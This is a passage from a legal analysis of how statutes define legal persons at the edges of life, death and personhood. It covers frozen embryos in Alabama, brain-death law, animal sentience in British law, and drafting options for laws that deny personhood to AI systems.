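Artificial wombs would further complicate the legal definition of birth. In 2017 a team in Philadelphia reported keeping premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. If doctors moved a human foetus from the womb into such a bag, it would legally be born, because it would have left its mother with a beating heart. Yet its lungs would still be full of fluid, and it would go on developing as before. A foetus grown in the bag from an IVF embryo would never have left a mother, so on a literal reading it could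 not be born at all, even after it was taken out and cried.

The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court of Alabama's *LePage v. The Center for Reproductive Medicine* (2024) similarly argued that if the law protected unborn children only inside a womb, a toddler who had developed in a laboratory would have no protection. Justice Cook, dissenting, replied that the technology did not exist and that the legislature could deal with it if it ever did. Any court would surely find a way to protect the toddler. The harder question is when protection should begin for a foetus still in an artificial womb, and the existing definitions of birth give no sensible answer.

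### Embryos as children in Alabama

The Alabama case began in December 2020, when a hospital patient walked through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic in Mobile. The patient picked up several frozen embryos and dropped them when the cold burned the patient's hand. Three couples sued under an 1872 statute that lets parents seek punitive damages for the death of a "minor child".

In February 2024 the court held that a frozen embryo was a minor child. It read the phrase to mean a member of the human species from fertilisation until adulthood, which amounts to a species test. The majority took this definition from dictionaries and from the court's decisions since 2011, which had applied the 1872 Act to foetuses too young to survive outside the womb. No legislature had written the definition into the Act. The majority added that a 2018 amendment to the state constitution, which affirms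 the rights of unborn children, would settle any ambiguity in the embryos' favour.

Both sides accepted that an unborn child is a human being from fertilisation, so the court had to decide only whether being outside a womb made a difference.

The judges also disagreed about the purpose of the born-alive rule. The majority described it mainly as a rule of evidence, from a time when doctors could seldom prove what had killed a foetus. On that view, better medicine removes the reason for the rule. Cook argued that it was part of the definition of a person, so only the legislature could change it. Alabama's legislature had done so in 2006, when it extended the homicide laws to an unborn child "in utero", and Cook inferred that the change did not cover frozen embryos. The majority replied that civil claims had to cover at least everyone the criminal law covered, but could cover more.

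Cook has the better argument about what legislators meant in 1872, when nobody could keep an embryo outside the body. The House of Lords faced a similar problem with cloned embryos, but it was interpreting a statute that Parliament had written to regulate embryos. An Act about the deaths of children is weaker evidence of what its drafters would have wanted for a frozen embryo. The court relied heavily on the 2011 precedent, which neither side had asked it to overrule.

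Three large IVF providers in Alabama stopped treating patients after the ruling. Less than three weeks later, Governor Kay Ivey signed a law to protect them, which she called a "short-term measure". According to Fortune (2024), legislators avoided proposals to settle the legal status of embryos. The Alabama Legislature's *House Health Reported Substitute for SB159* (2024), a committee's version of the bill, would bar lawsuits and prosecutions against people "providing or receiving services related to in vitro fertilization" over the death of an embryo. Manufacturers of IVF equipment would owe at most the price of the affected treatment cycle.

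The legislature therefore left the embryo's status as a child in place and removed most of its consequences. This got the clinics working again quickly, but a clinic that thawed a couple's embryos without permission would seem to be immune, so the couple might have less protection than if the law treated the embryos as their property. The patient who dropped the embryos would probably not be immune, because wandering into a clinic is not receiving IVF services.

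The ruling on status still stands. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review it in October 2024 (Bloomberg Government, *Justices Pass on Alabama’s in Vitro Fertilization Ruling*, 2024), and the suit that produced it later ended when a couple dropped their claim, according to ABC News.

The same embryo can have a different status elsewhere. Cromer (2026) explains in *Embryo personhood, once on the margins of abortion debates* that American patients who give embryos to others usually transfer them by contract as personal property. Yet a federal grant notice from June 2026 describes frozen embryos as "children who already exist".

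This uncertainty affects people outside the states with personhood laws. For *IVF Patients, Doctors Navigate Fetal Personhood Laws’ Unknowns*, Weinstock (2026) interviewed Allison Mertzman, who lived in California and stored nine embryos in Michigan. In 2022 she and her wife had the clinic destroy them, partly because they feared legal trouble if the embryos thawed while crossing a state with such a law.

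### Death

Before ventilators, a person who permanently lost all brain function soon stopped breathing, and their heart stopped. Doctors could therefore use breathing and heartbeat to identify death without asking which organ mattered. A ventilator can keep the lungs and heart going after the brain has stopped working. Under the old test, a surgeon who took organs from such a patient might be guilty of homicide, and a murderer could argue that the victim had died only because doctors switched off the machine.

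In 1980 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act with help from the American Bar Association, the American Medical Association and a presidential commission. Under the Act, a person is dead if either breathing and circulation or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" have irreversibly stopped. Doctors must apply either criterion "in accordance with accepted medical standards".

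The drafters kept the old criterion, which still covers nearly every death, and added a new one for patients on ventilators. *By Statute or by Common Law?* (Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, 2024) puts brain-based determinations at less than 0.5% of American deaths. The drafters had legislators choose the criteria and doctors choose the tests. This lets doctors adopt better tests without a new statute, but it works only if the tests detect what the criteria describe.

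About half of patients diagnosed as brain dead still have a working hypothalamus, according to The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps control how concentrated the urine is. The usual tests look for coma, absent brainstem reflexes and an inability to breathe unaided, and a patient can meet all three criteria while some of the hypothalamus still works. No country requires doctors to test for loss of the hormones that the hypothalamus and pituitary gland release, according to Scientific American.

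Counting only the important brain functions is a reasonable policy, but it is hard to find in the words "all functions of the entire brain". A defender of current practice could say that the phrase was only ever meant to cover those functions.

The reason for the brain criterion has also weakened. According to *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on the Act's history, the drafters relied on evidence that the brain integrates the body, so that the body soon dies without it. It is now clear that biological life can continue for years after brain death. In 2013 doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath brain dead. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law lets families reject a brain-based diagnosis on religious grounds. Her body survived until 2018, and each state issued a death certificate for her.

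This matters for any species test that requires a "living" member of *Homo sapiens*. Whether McMath met that requirement in 2015 depends on whether "living" is defined biologically or legally. A drafter who does not specify which definition applies leaves the choice to a court.

In 2021 the commission set up a committee to revise the Act. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent" as one question for the committee. A loss of function is irreversible if nobody could restore the function, and permanent if the function will not return on its own and nobody will try to restore it. The difference matters when doctors stop life support and remove organs a few minutes after the heart stops, because they could sometimes have restarted the heart.

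Another proposal would have replaced "all functions of the entire brain" with permanent coma, permanent loss of unaided breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. This would have matched the law's wording to the tests doctors use. In *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act*, the National Catholic Bioethics Center objected that the change would let doctors declare people in a persistent coma dead. The objection leaves out the other two conditions, which most patients in a coma do not meet. But the centre was right that the change would have made some patients with remaining brain function legally dead, although doctors already declare such patients dead in practice.

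The commission paused the work indefinitely in the autumn of 2023 because it doubted that states would widely adopt any new text. Thumma, Weeks and Farahany, who held senior posts on the drafting committee, hope the pause will allow more public debate. They note that revising an existing law faces different hurdles from writing one where none exists. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, which responds to an article from late 2025, describes the effort as abandoned. Nearly every state still bases its law on the 1980 wording.

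### A newborn without most of her brain

Florida had not adopted the uniform text when its Supreme Court considered the case of T.A.C.P., a baby born in 1992 with anencephaly. She had a brainstem but no working upper brain, and she could never have become conscious. Her parents asked doctors to declare her dead because they wanted to donate her organs to other children. The doctors refused because they feared liability.

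An anencephalic baby's organs are usually no longer fit for transplant by the time she meets the test of whole-brain death. Donating them would therefore require the law to count her as dead while her heart was beating.

Florida's brain-death statute did not cover her because it applied only when machines were maintaining a patient's breathing and circulation, and she was breathing unaided at the time of the hearing. But the statute also stated that it was not the only standard for determining death, so the judges could add another. They adopted the heart-and-lung test as part of the state's common law, and by that test she was alive. They declined to create a further rule for anencephaly.

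The judges' main reason was that doctors and ethicists had reached no consensus. A medical task force found only 12 successful transplants from anencephalic donors by 1990, although between 30% and 50% of children under two who needed a transplant died waiting. Some lawyers feared that the rule would be extended to other people who could not think, and some physicians had already proposed taking organs from infants with less severe defects. The task force had limited that risk by defining anencephaly with four physical criteria, including the absence of recognisable cerebral hemispheres. The judges refused even though they stressed that T.A.C.P. met all four.

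She died nine days after birth, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Life Ruling for Baby With Brain Defect Upheld* (1992). Florida's definitions of birth and death gave her the same status as any other newborn for those nine days. Children who might have received her organs were worse off as a result, though the medical evidence suggests there would have been few of them.

### Animals

British law protects vertebrates more readily than other animals. The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 requires a licence for experiments that may cause pain or lasting harm. It originally covered only vertebrates other than humans, but ministers could add invertebrates without a new Act of Parliament. In 1993 they added the first, the common octopus. Regulations that took effect in 2013 extended protection to all living cephalopods, including squid, cuttlefish and other octopuses.

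The bill that became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 originally covered only vertebrates. In November 2021 the government moved an amendment to add cephalopods and decapod crustaceans, such as crabs and lobsters, after a review by the London School of Economics found strong evidence that they were sentient. The Act defines an animal as "any vertebrate other than homo sapiens", any cephalopod or any decapod crustacean. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve, but cannot remove an animal from the list. According to the official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, the minister may add a type of invertebrate after concluding that it is sentient.

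Parliament declared crabs sentient by statute, as the Ohio bill would declare AI non-sentient. Both leave a scientific question to politicians, but British ministers can recognise other invertebrates as sentient if new evidence supports it, whereas Ohio's wording would apply "for all purposes" until the legislature changed it. The ministers' power covers only animals, so they could not use it to add a computer or, probably, a brain organoid.

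The Act sets up an Animal Sentience Committee, which reports on whether ministers have properly considered how their policies affect animals, and ministers must answer its reports in Parliament. It doesn't make crabs legal persons or forbid anyone to hurt them. Adding a group to the Act's list therefore has few direct consequences. That probably made it easier for the government to accept crabs and lobsters, since fishing boats and restaurants didn't have to change anything.

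The Animal Sentience Committee complains in its January 2026 report, *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of ‘animals’*, that other laws have kept their own lists.

| Law | Fish | Octopuses | Crabs and lobsters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966, as the profession's regulator reads it | No | No | No |
| Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 | Yes | Yes | No |
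| Animal Welfare Act 2006 | Yes | No | No |
| Welfare of Farmed Animals (England) Regulations 2007 | No | No | No |
| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A scientist therefore needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not for the same experiment on a lobster. The committee recommends that the other laws refer to the 2022 definition, so that adding an animal to it would update them all.

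The case is strong for research, because the licence exists to limit suffering and the government's own evidence indicates that lobsters can suffer. It is weaker for the Veterinary Surgeons Act, which decides who may treat an animal. Workers who are not vets routinely anaesthetise farmed fish, and marine scientists diagnose disease in invertebrates. They would need new exemptions to continue if the definition changed, as the committee acknowledges. Ministers might also hesitate to add an insect to the 2022 Act if a shared definition meant that doing so placed new duties on farmers and laboratories.

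A power to update a legal definition may go unused. The *Animal Welfare Act 2006* makes it a crime to cause an animal unnecessary suffering. It has always let ministers extend this protection to invertebrates, but twenty years later it still covers only vertebrates.

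## Which drafting choices hold up across the cases?

A definition of legal personhood should give courts a clear answer now and still work when new kinds of entity are built or grown, but these aims conflict. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, a study of rules for information technology, argues that legislators should avoid tying a rule to a particular technology, but only as far as people can still tell how the rule applies. The right balance depends partly on how fast the technology is changing and how urgently people need certainty. In British embryo law, the precise fertilisation wording of 1990 failed when cloning arrived. The broader phrase that replaced it, "a live human embryo", has lasted but leaves the status of embryo models unclear.

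Wording can also outlast the circumstances it was written for. Alexander and Simon compare Ohio's bill to a permanent speed limit of 10 miles an hour, set in the 1700s for all wheeled transport. The limit would have suited carts, but it would now apply to aeroplanes too.

Not every new technology needs a new law. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses observes that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) identifies four problems that technology causes: a legislature may need a new rule to ban, restrict or encourage the technology; people may be unsure how an old rule applies; the old rule may cover too much or too little; or the rule may become obsolete.

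Brain organoids make it uncertain how Idaho's list applies, and cloning made the British definition of an embryo too narrow. Favaretto Salvador (2026) treats obsolescence as a legal failure caused by change that lawmakers did not anticipate. The paper cites Bennett Moses's example of California's presumptions about paternity, which the state eventually revised after paternity tests became available. DNA tests later misled a court about Lydia Fairchild, whose body contained two genomes, so replacing a legal rule with a scientific one does not guarantee that the new rule will last.

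A common recommendation is to make the law "technology-neutral". Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that people use the term in several senses and questions whether neutrality achieves what legislators want. A species test illustrates this ambiguity. It mentions no technology, so no new product can make it out of date, but it is hardly neutral between living and artificial minds because it excludes every machine, whatever the machine can do.

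### Where each technique fails

The laws, bills and proposals on boundary entities use ten main techniques. Each has an advantage but handles at least one real or plausible case badly.

A species test covers a newborn, a man with advanced dementia and a woman with a speech implant without anyone having to assess their abilities. It doesn't settle the status of a monkey embryo that has become one-third human, because biologists have no agreed way to assign such an organism to a species. An exclusion list lets a judge see at once that a chatbot or a river cannot be a person, but it works only for things its drafters thought of. For example, no category on Idaho's list fits a brain organoid well.

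A definition by origin, such as one that requires a fertilised human egg, is easy to apply because clinics and laboratories keep records, but it would exclude a cloned baby, who would be as human as any other child. A developmental-potential test can cover a new way of making embryos without naming it, but it fails for an embryo model made from stem cells because nobody can safely measure the model's potential. A predominance test can classify mixtures that belong to no single species, but it would probably class the Stanford mice's brains as mouse brains, despite their human cortex.

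Two other techniques adjust what a ban covers. A residual clause, which ends a list with words such as "any other", can catch things the list missed. The one in the Utah Code covers only members of a taxonomic domain, so it would miss a whole-brain emulation. A savings clause stops a ban from abolishing companies. It also protects a company run by AI, because it preserves the company's status no matter who or what makes the decisions.

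The remaining techniques let the law change over time or vary from one right to another. A delegated power lets a minister or agency update a definition without a new statute, but the definition stays the same until somebody uses the power, which is why Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006 still leaves out octopuses. A sunset clause or review trigger makes legislators reconsider a rule they might otherwise leave alone. It would not help doctors who needed an answer the day a human-monkey chimera was born alive. Separate definitions for separate rights let a legislature protect a being from cruelty without letting it vote, but they can leave a right useless. For example, an emulation could have a right not to be deleted that nobody had standing to enforce in court.

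### Seven rules and six entities

The table below treats each technique as if it were a state's only rule on who can be a legal person. "In" means the entity could be a legal person under the rule, "out" means it could not, and "undetermined" means a court could reasonably decide either way. The implant user is someone like the man with ALS who speaks through a decoder. The company is an LLC with no human members that follows a program's decisions. The embryo is a macaque embryo in which a third of the cells are human.

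| Rule | Organoid on a chip | Implant user | Emulation | AI-run company | Rat with human neurons | Human-monkey embryo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species test: a living member of *Homo sapiens* | Out | In | Out | Out | Out | Undetermined |
| Exclusion list: anything except AI, software, machines, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects | Undetermined | In | Out | Undetermined | Out | Undetermined |
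| The same list with a savings clause for all companies | Undetermined | In | Out | In | Out | Undetermined |
| Origin: began as a human egg fertilised by human sperm | Out | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Potential: is, or could develop into, a human being | Out | In | Out | Out | Out | Undetermined |
| Predominance: mostly living human tissue, by weight | Undetermined | In | Out | Out | Out | Out |
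| Utah's residual clause on its own | In | In | In | In | Out | Undetermined |

The table has no rows for delegated powers or sunset clauses because they change an answer later instead of giving one now. It also has no row for separate definitions because they give a different answer for each right.

The last row may be the most surprising, because Utah's catch-all looks like the broadest rule in the table but clearly excludes only the rat. Other items on the actual statute's list would probably exclude the emulation. But a catch-all is meant to cover what the list misses, and Utah's covers only organisms.

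British law has a better example in *Prohibitions in connection with genetic material not of human origin*, a section of the amended 1990 Act. It forbids anyone to place in a woman a human admixed embryo or "any other embryo that is not a human embryo". The second phrase covers all nonhuman embryos, including kinds that nobody has made yet, but it would not cover an embryo model unless a court accepted that the model was an embryo.

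The origin rule is the only one that leaves no case undetermined, but this does not make it the best. It settles the status of the human-monkey embryo by looking only at the egg the embryo started from. The same test would give a clear but wrong answer for a cloned baby. Even Karen Keegan, who developed from two fertilised eggs that fused, would count as a person only if a judge read "a human egg" generously.

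Four of the rules exclude the AI-run company only because they exclude every company. A savings clause that restores personhood to companies also restores it to the AI-run one. AI Frontiers notes that the state bans do not address whether a nonperson can run a corporation, and suggests that such companies may soon provide evidence about whether legal incentives affect how AI agents behave. A legislature that wanted only to deny rights to the AI itself could accept personhood for the company it runs.

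The predominance rule leaves the organoid's status undetermined because the tissue is entirely human but weighs less than the chip and its casing. The rule excludes the embryo because only a third of its cells are human.

All seven rules admit the implant user and exclude the rat. Each is a whole organism whose parents belonged to the same species, so the biological tests agree.

### A model clause

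Suppose that a legislature wants to deny personhood to today's AI systems while protecting every human being now alive. The following clause is the author's illustration and does not come from any bill:

> (1) Every living human being is a legal person. (2) No artificial intelligence is a legal person. (3) This section does not affect the legal personhood of companies or public bodies.

The rat causes no difficulty, because it is not a human being and the clause leaves the law on animals as it was. The AI-run company remains a legal person under subsection 3, which is consistent with the legislature's aim because the AI itself still has no rights.

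The implant user should be safe under subsection 1, but the clause does not settle which subsection prevails if someone argues that the patient and the device together are an artificial intelligence. The clause should rule out that argument, even though it is a poor one.

It is unclear whether the organoid on a chip or an emulation is an "artificial intelligence", since the term has no definition. If subsection 2 does cover emulations, it excludes them permanently, although the legislature was concerned only with present systems.

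Defining a legal person as a "living human being" is a worse mistake, because the phrase could include any human embryo. A clause about AI might then make every frozen embryo in the state a legal person. Alabama's Supreme Court similarly read "minor child" to include frozen embryos. Even under that reading, the clause would not settle whether a human-monkey embryo was human.

One revision deals with most of these problems:

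> (1) Every human being who has been born, and who is not dead under this state's law on death, is a legal person. No implant, graft or artificial body part changes this. (2) Until 1 January 2037, no computer program is a legal person, and neither is a machine that runs one. This subsection does not apply to a human being. (3) This section does not change the legal status of companies, public bodies, animals, human tissue, or human beings before birth.

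A judge can recognise a computer program without deciding whether it is intelligent, so subsection 2 clearly excludes the emulation until 2037. For the organoid on a chip, subsection 2 covers the software and the machine, while subsection 3 leaves the tissue under existing property law. The implant user counts as a person, and subsection 2 can no longer be used against them. Companies keep their status regardless of when they were formed, which avoids the uncertainty that Idaho's date created. Only subsection 2 expires, because the personhood of human beings should not depend on renewing a law.

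The revised clause still fails in several ways. If a human-monkey chimera were born alive, "human being" would not settle its status. The drafter could add a presumption that a newborn of doubtful status is human until a court decides otherwise. Without a minimum share of human cells, though, that might protect a macaque with only a few as a person, and setting a minimum would bring back the problems of a predominance test. A child who grew from an IVF embryo entirely in an artificial womb might never count as "born". The clause would clearly exclude a conscious emulation in 2035, perhaps unjustly. The ban would not cover a future machine that learned through its physical circuits without running a program, but the legislature did not set out to cover such machines.

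A legislature could also ban particular rights instead of personhood in general. Wisconsin's AB 959, one of the exclusion bills that AI Frontiers counts in 12 states since 2022, was broader. It would have barred AI systems from marrying and from having any other legal right or responsibility. AI Frontiers prefers targeted bans, which could cover access to bank accounts or the stock market and would still make sense if AI systems turned out to be conscious. But each ban leaves gaps, because an AI with no bank account could still direct a company that had one.

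### Deadlines and scientific triggers

The 2037 date follows a proposal by Tony Rost, executive director of The Harder Problem. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Rost objects that none of the state laws and bills on AI personhood includes a sunset clause or any way to review the science. Oklahoma, for example, could have given its bill a ten-year sunset, so that the ban would apply immediately but lapse unless legislators renewed it, as Congress does with some surveillance laws.

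At a minimum, Rost would require the legislature to review the ban if a body such as the National Academies, which advise the United States on science, found that scientists' understanding of AI cognition had materially changed.

Rost accepts that no current AI system is a strong candidate for consciousness. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. If a law without a review clause declared that AI is not conscious, and this was or became false, nothing in the law would prompt anyone to correct it.

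Rost also compares the bans to the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which stopped the Centers for Disease Control from using federal money to promote gun control. The amendment did not forbid research on gun violence, yet Rost reports that funding for it fell by 96 per cent and stayed low for 24 years. The comparison is loose, as Rost partly concedes, because the state laws do not restrict research money, but it does show that officials can treat a narrow law as a broader warning.

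Two of the models that reformers cite don't work the way the reformers describe. Rost credits Britain with setting up a committee on animal sentience instead of legislating which species qualify, but the 2022 Act does list the animals it covers. Alexander and Simon describe the model law on brain death as frequently reviewed and updated, but its wording still dates from 1980. Both examples better support a stable statute that leaves the details to others, which is close to the multi-level legislation Koops recommends.

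Critics of sunset clauses can reply that a standing review invites lobbying and makes the law uncertain. AI companies would know the date years ahead, and some would press for the ban to lapse, while others might want to keep it because software without rights is simpler to own. Businesses and courts could not count on the rule after the deadline. Legislatures also miss deadlines. Idaho's administrative rules used to expire every year unless the legislature renewed them, and in 2019 it adjourned without doing so. The governor's office then had to decide which rules to reissue.

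These costs are modest for a ban on AI personhood, because if it lapsed, judges could consider the question again but no AI would automatically become a person. Liebman knows of no court or jurisdiction that has recognised a robot or AI as a legal person, apart from Saudi Arabia's supposed grant of citizenship to a robot named Sophia in 2017, which was probably a publicity stunt. A sunset would be much riskier for a law that people relied on, such as one that let AI-run companies own houses. If a court recognised an AI as a person after the ban lapsed, a legislature renewing the ban would have to add a savings clause to preserve that status or accept that it was taking it away.

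A review trigger is safer than a sunset clause because the ban stays in force while legislators deliberate. But lobbyists might then turn to the expert body that decides what counts as a material change. The trigger also cannot guarantee a serious review, because a later legislature could repeal the requirement or hold only a perfunctory hearing. A long sunset, with an expert report due a year before the deadline, would give legislators a reason to act and evidence to consider.

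### Who should decide the undetermined cases

Judges reading for purpose did well with the cloned embryo because the British Act had one clear purpose, but the American bans have several. An Idaho judge deciding whether an organoid, a piece of tissue in a dish, was an "inanimate object" would have to choose a purpose before interpreting the words. If the ban exists to protect farming and industry from lawsuits on behalf of nature, it has nothing to do with organoids. If it exists to reserve personhood for whole human beings, it would clearly exclude them.

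Judges reason by analogy where no statute applies. Ehrett expects that lawyers could argue for AI personhood from either the rights of companies or arguments about intelligent animals. These analogies support different kinds of status, since a company can make contracts and an elephant cannot.

Courts have been reluctant to extend personhood themselves. Judges in New York, Oregon and Connecticut told people suing on behalf of animals to take their case to the legislature. Liebman argues that this deference is misguided, because the legislative hearings in Idaho and Utah relied on false stories and seldom engaged with the policy questions. He accepts, though, that leaving the question to legislators is a credible position in the abstract.

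Two poor debates are good evidence against those two statutes but weak evidence about legislatures in general. Idaho's legislators corrected their bill before it excluded human beings, and Tennessee's legislators dropped definitions that would have affected much of the state's code. A judge has to work with the arguments and witnesses the two sides bring, while a legislature can call anyone and write the liability rules at the same time. But a judge has to give reasons and cannot put off a difficult case until next year.

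Ministers can change a definition faster than a legislature can, and the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as amended, shows how to limit that power. Ministers can only widen the ordinary definition of "embryo", so they cannot deprive an embryo of protection by redefining the word. The limit on the list of admixed embryos is looser, because ministers could apparently narrow an item without deleting it, for instance by changing "one or more animal cells" to "a hundred or more".

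A power like this is reasonable when it means a laboratory needs a licence. It would be harder to defend if it let an official declare new legal persons, who might then own property and sue. Limiting the power to additions would not solve this, because giving one entity a right usually puts a duty on someone else.

An expert body can establish facts, such as whether an organoid's tissues work together as an organism, but it has no special authority on whether an organism ought to have rights. It also needs officials who will consider its advice. The 1990 Act requires the HFEA to keep information about embryos under review, but to advise the health secretary on it only "if he asks it to do so". AI Frontiers suggests using a committee such as the National AI Advisory Committee, or state-level equivalents, and having researchers test proposals on a small scale.

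Expert advice is most useful when legislators can turn it into a rule that nobody has to argue about. The 14-day limit on embryo research is an example. The Act treats the primitive streak as having appeared by the end of day 14, not counting time in storage, even if a microscope would show otherwise. Biologists supplied the reason for the limit, but a laboratory can apply it with only a calendar and a record of when it froze the embryo.

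The best decision-maker therefore depends on the case. If a human-monkey chimera were born alive, its doctors would need to know within hours whether they had to treat it as a patient, and only a court could tell them in time. A legislature could direct courts in advance to protect the newborn as a human being until they had heard the evidence. Organoids are less urgent, so an expert body could identify signs of sentience, and a minister could then extend research rules without making the tissue a person. Emulations would need a legislature, because recognising one would raise questions about inheritance, marriage, debts and voting at once, and a judge could settle only those raised in the lawsuit.
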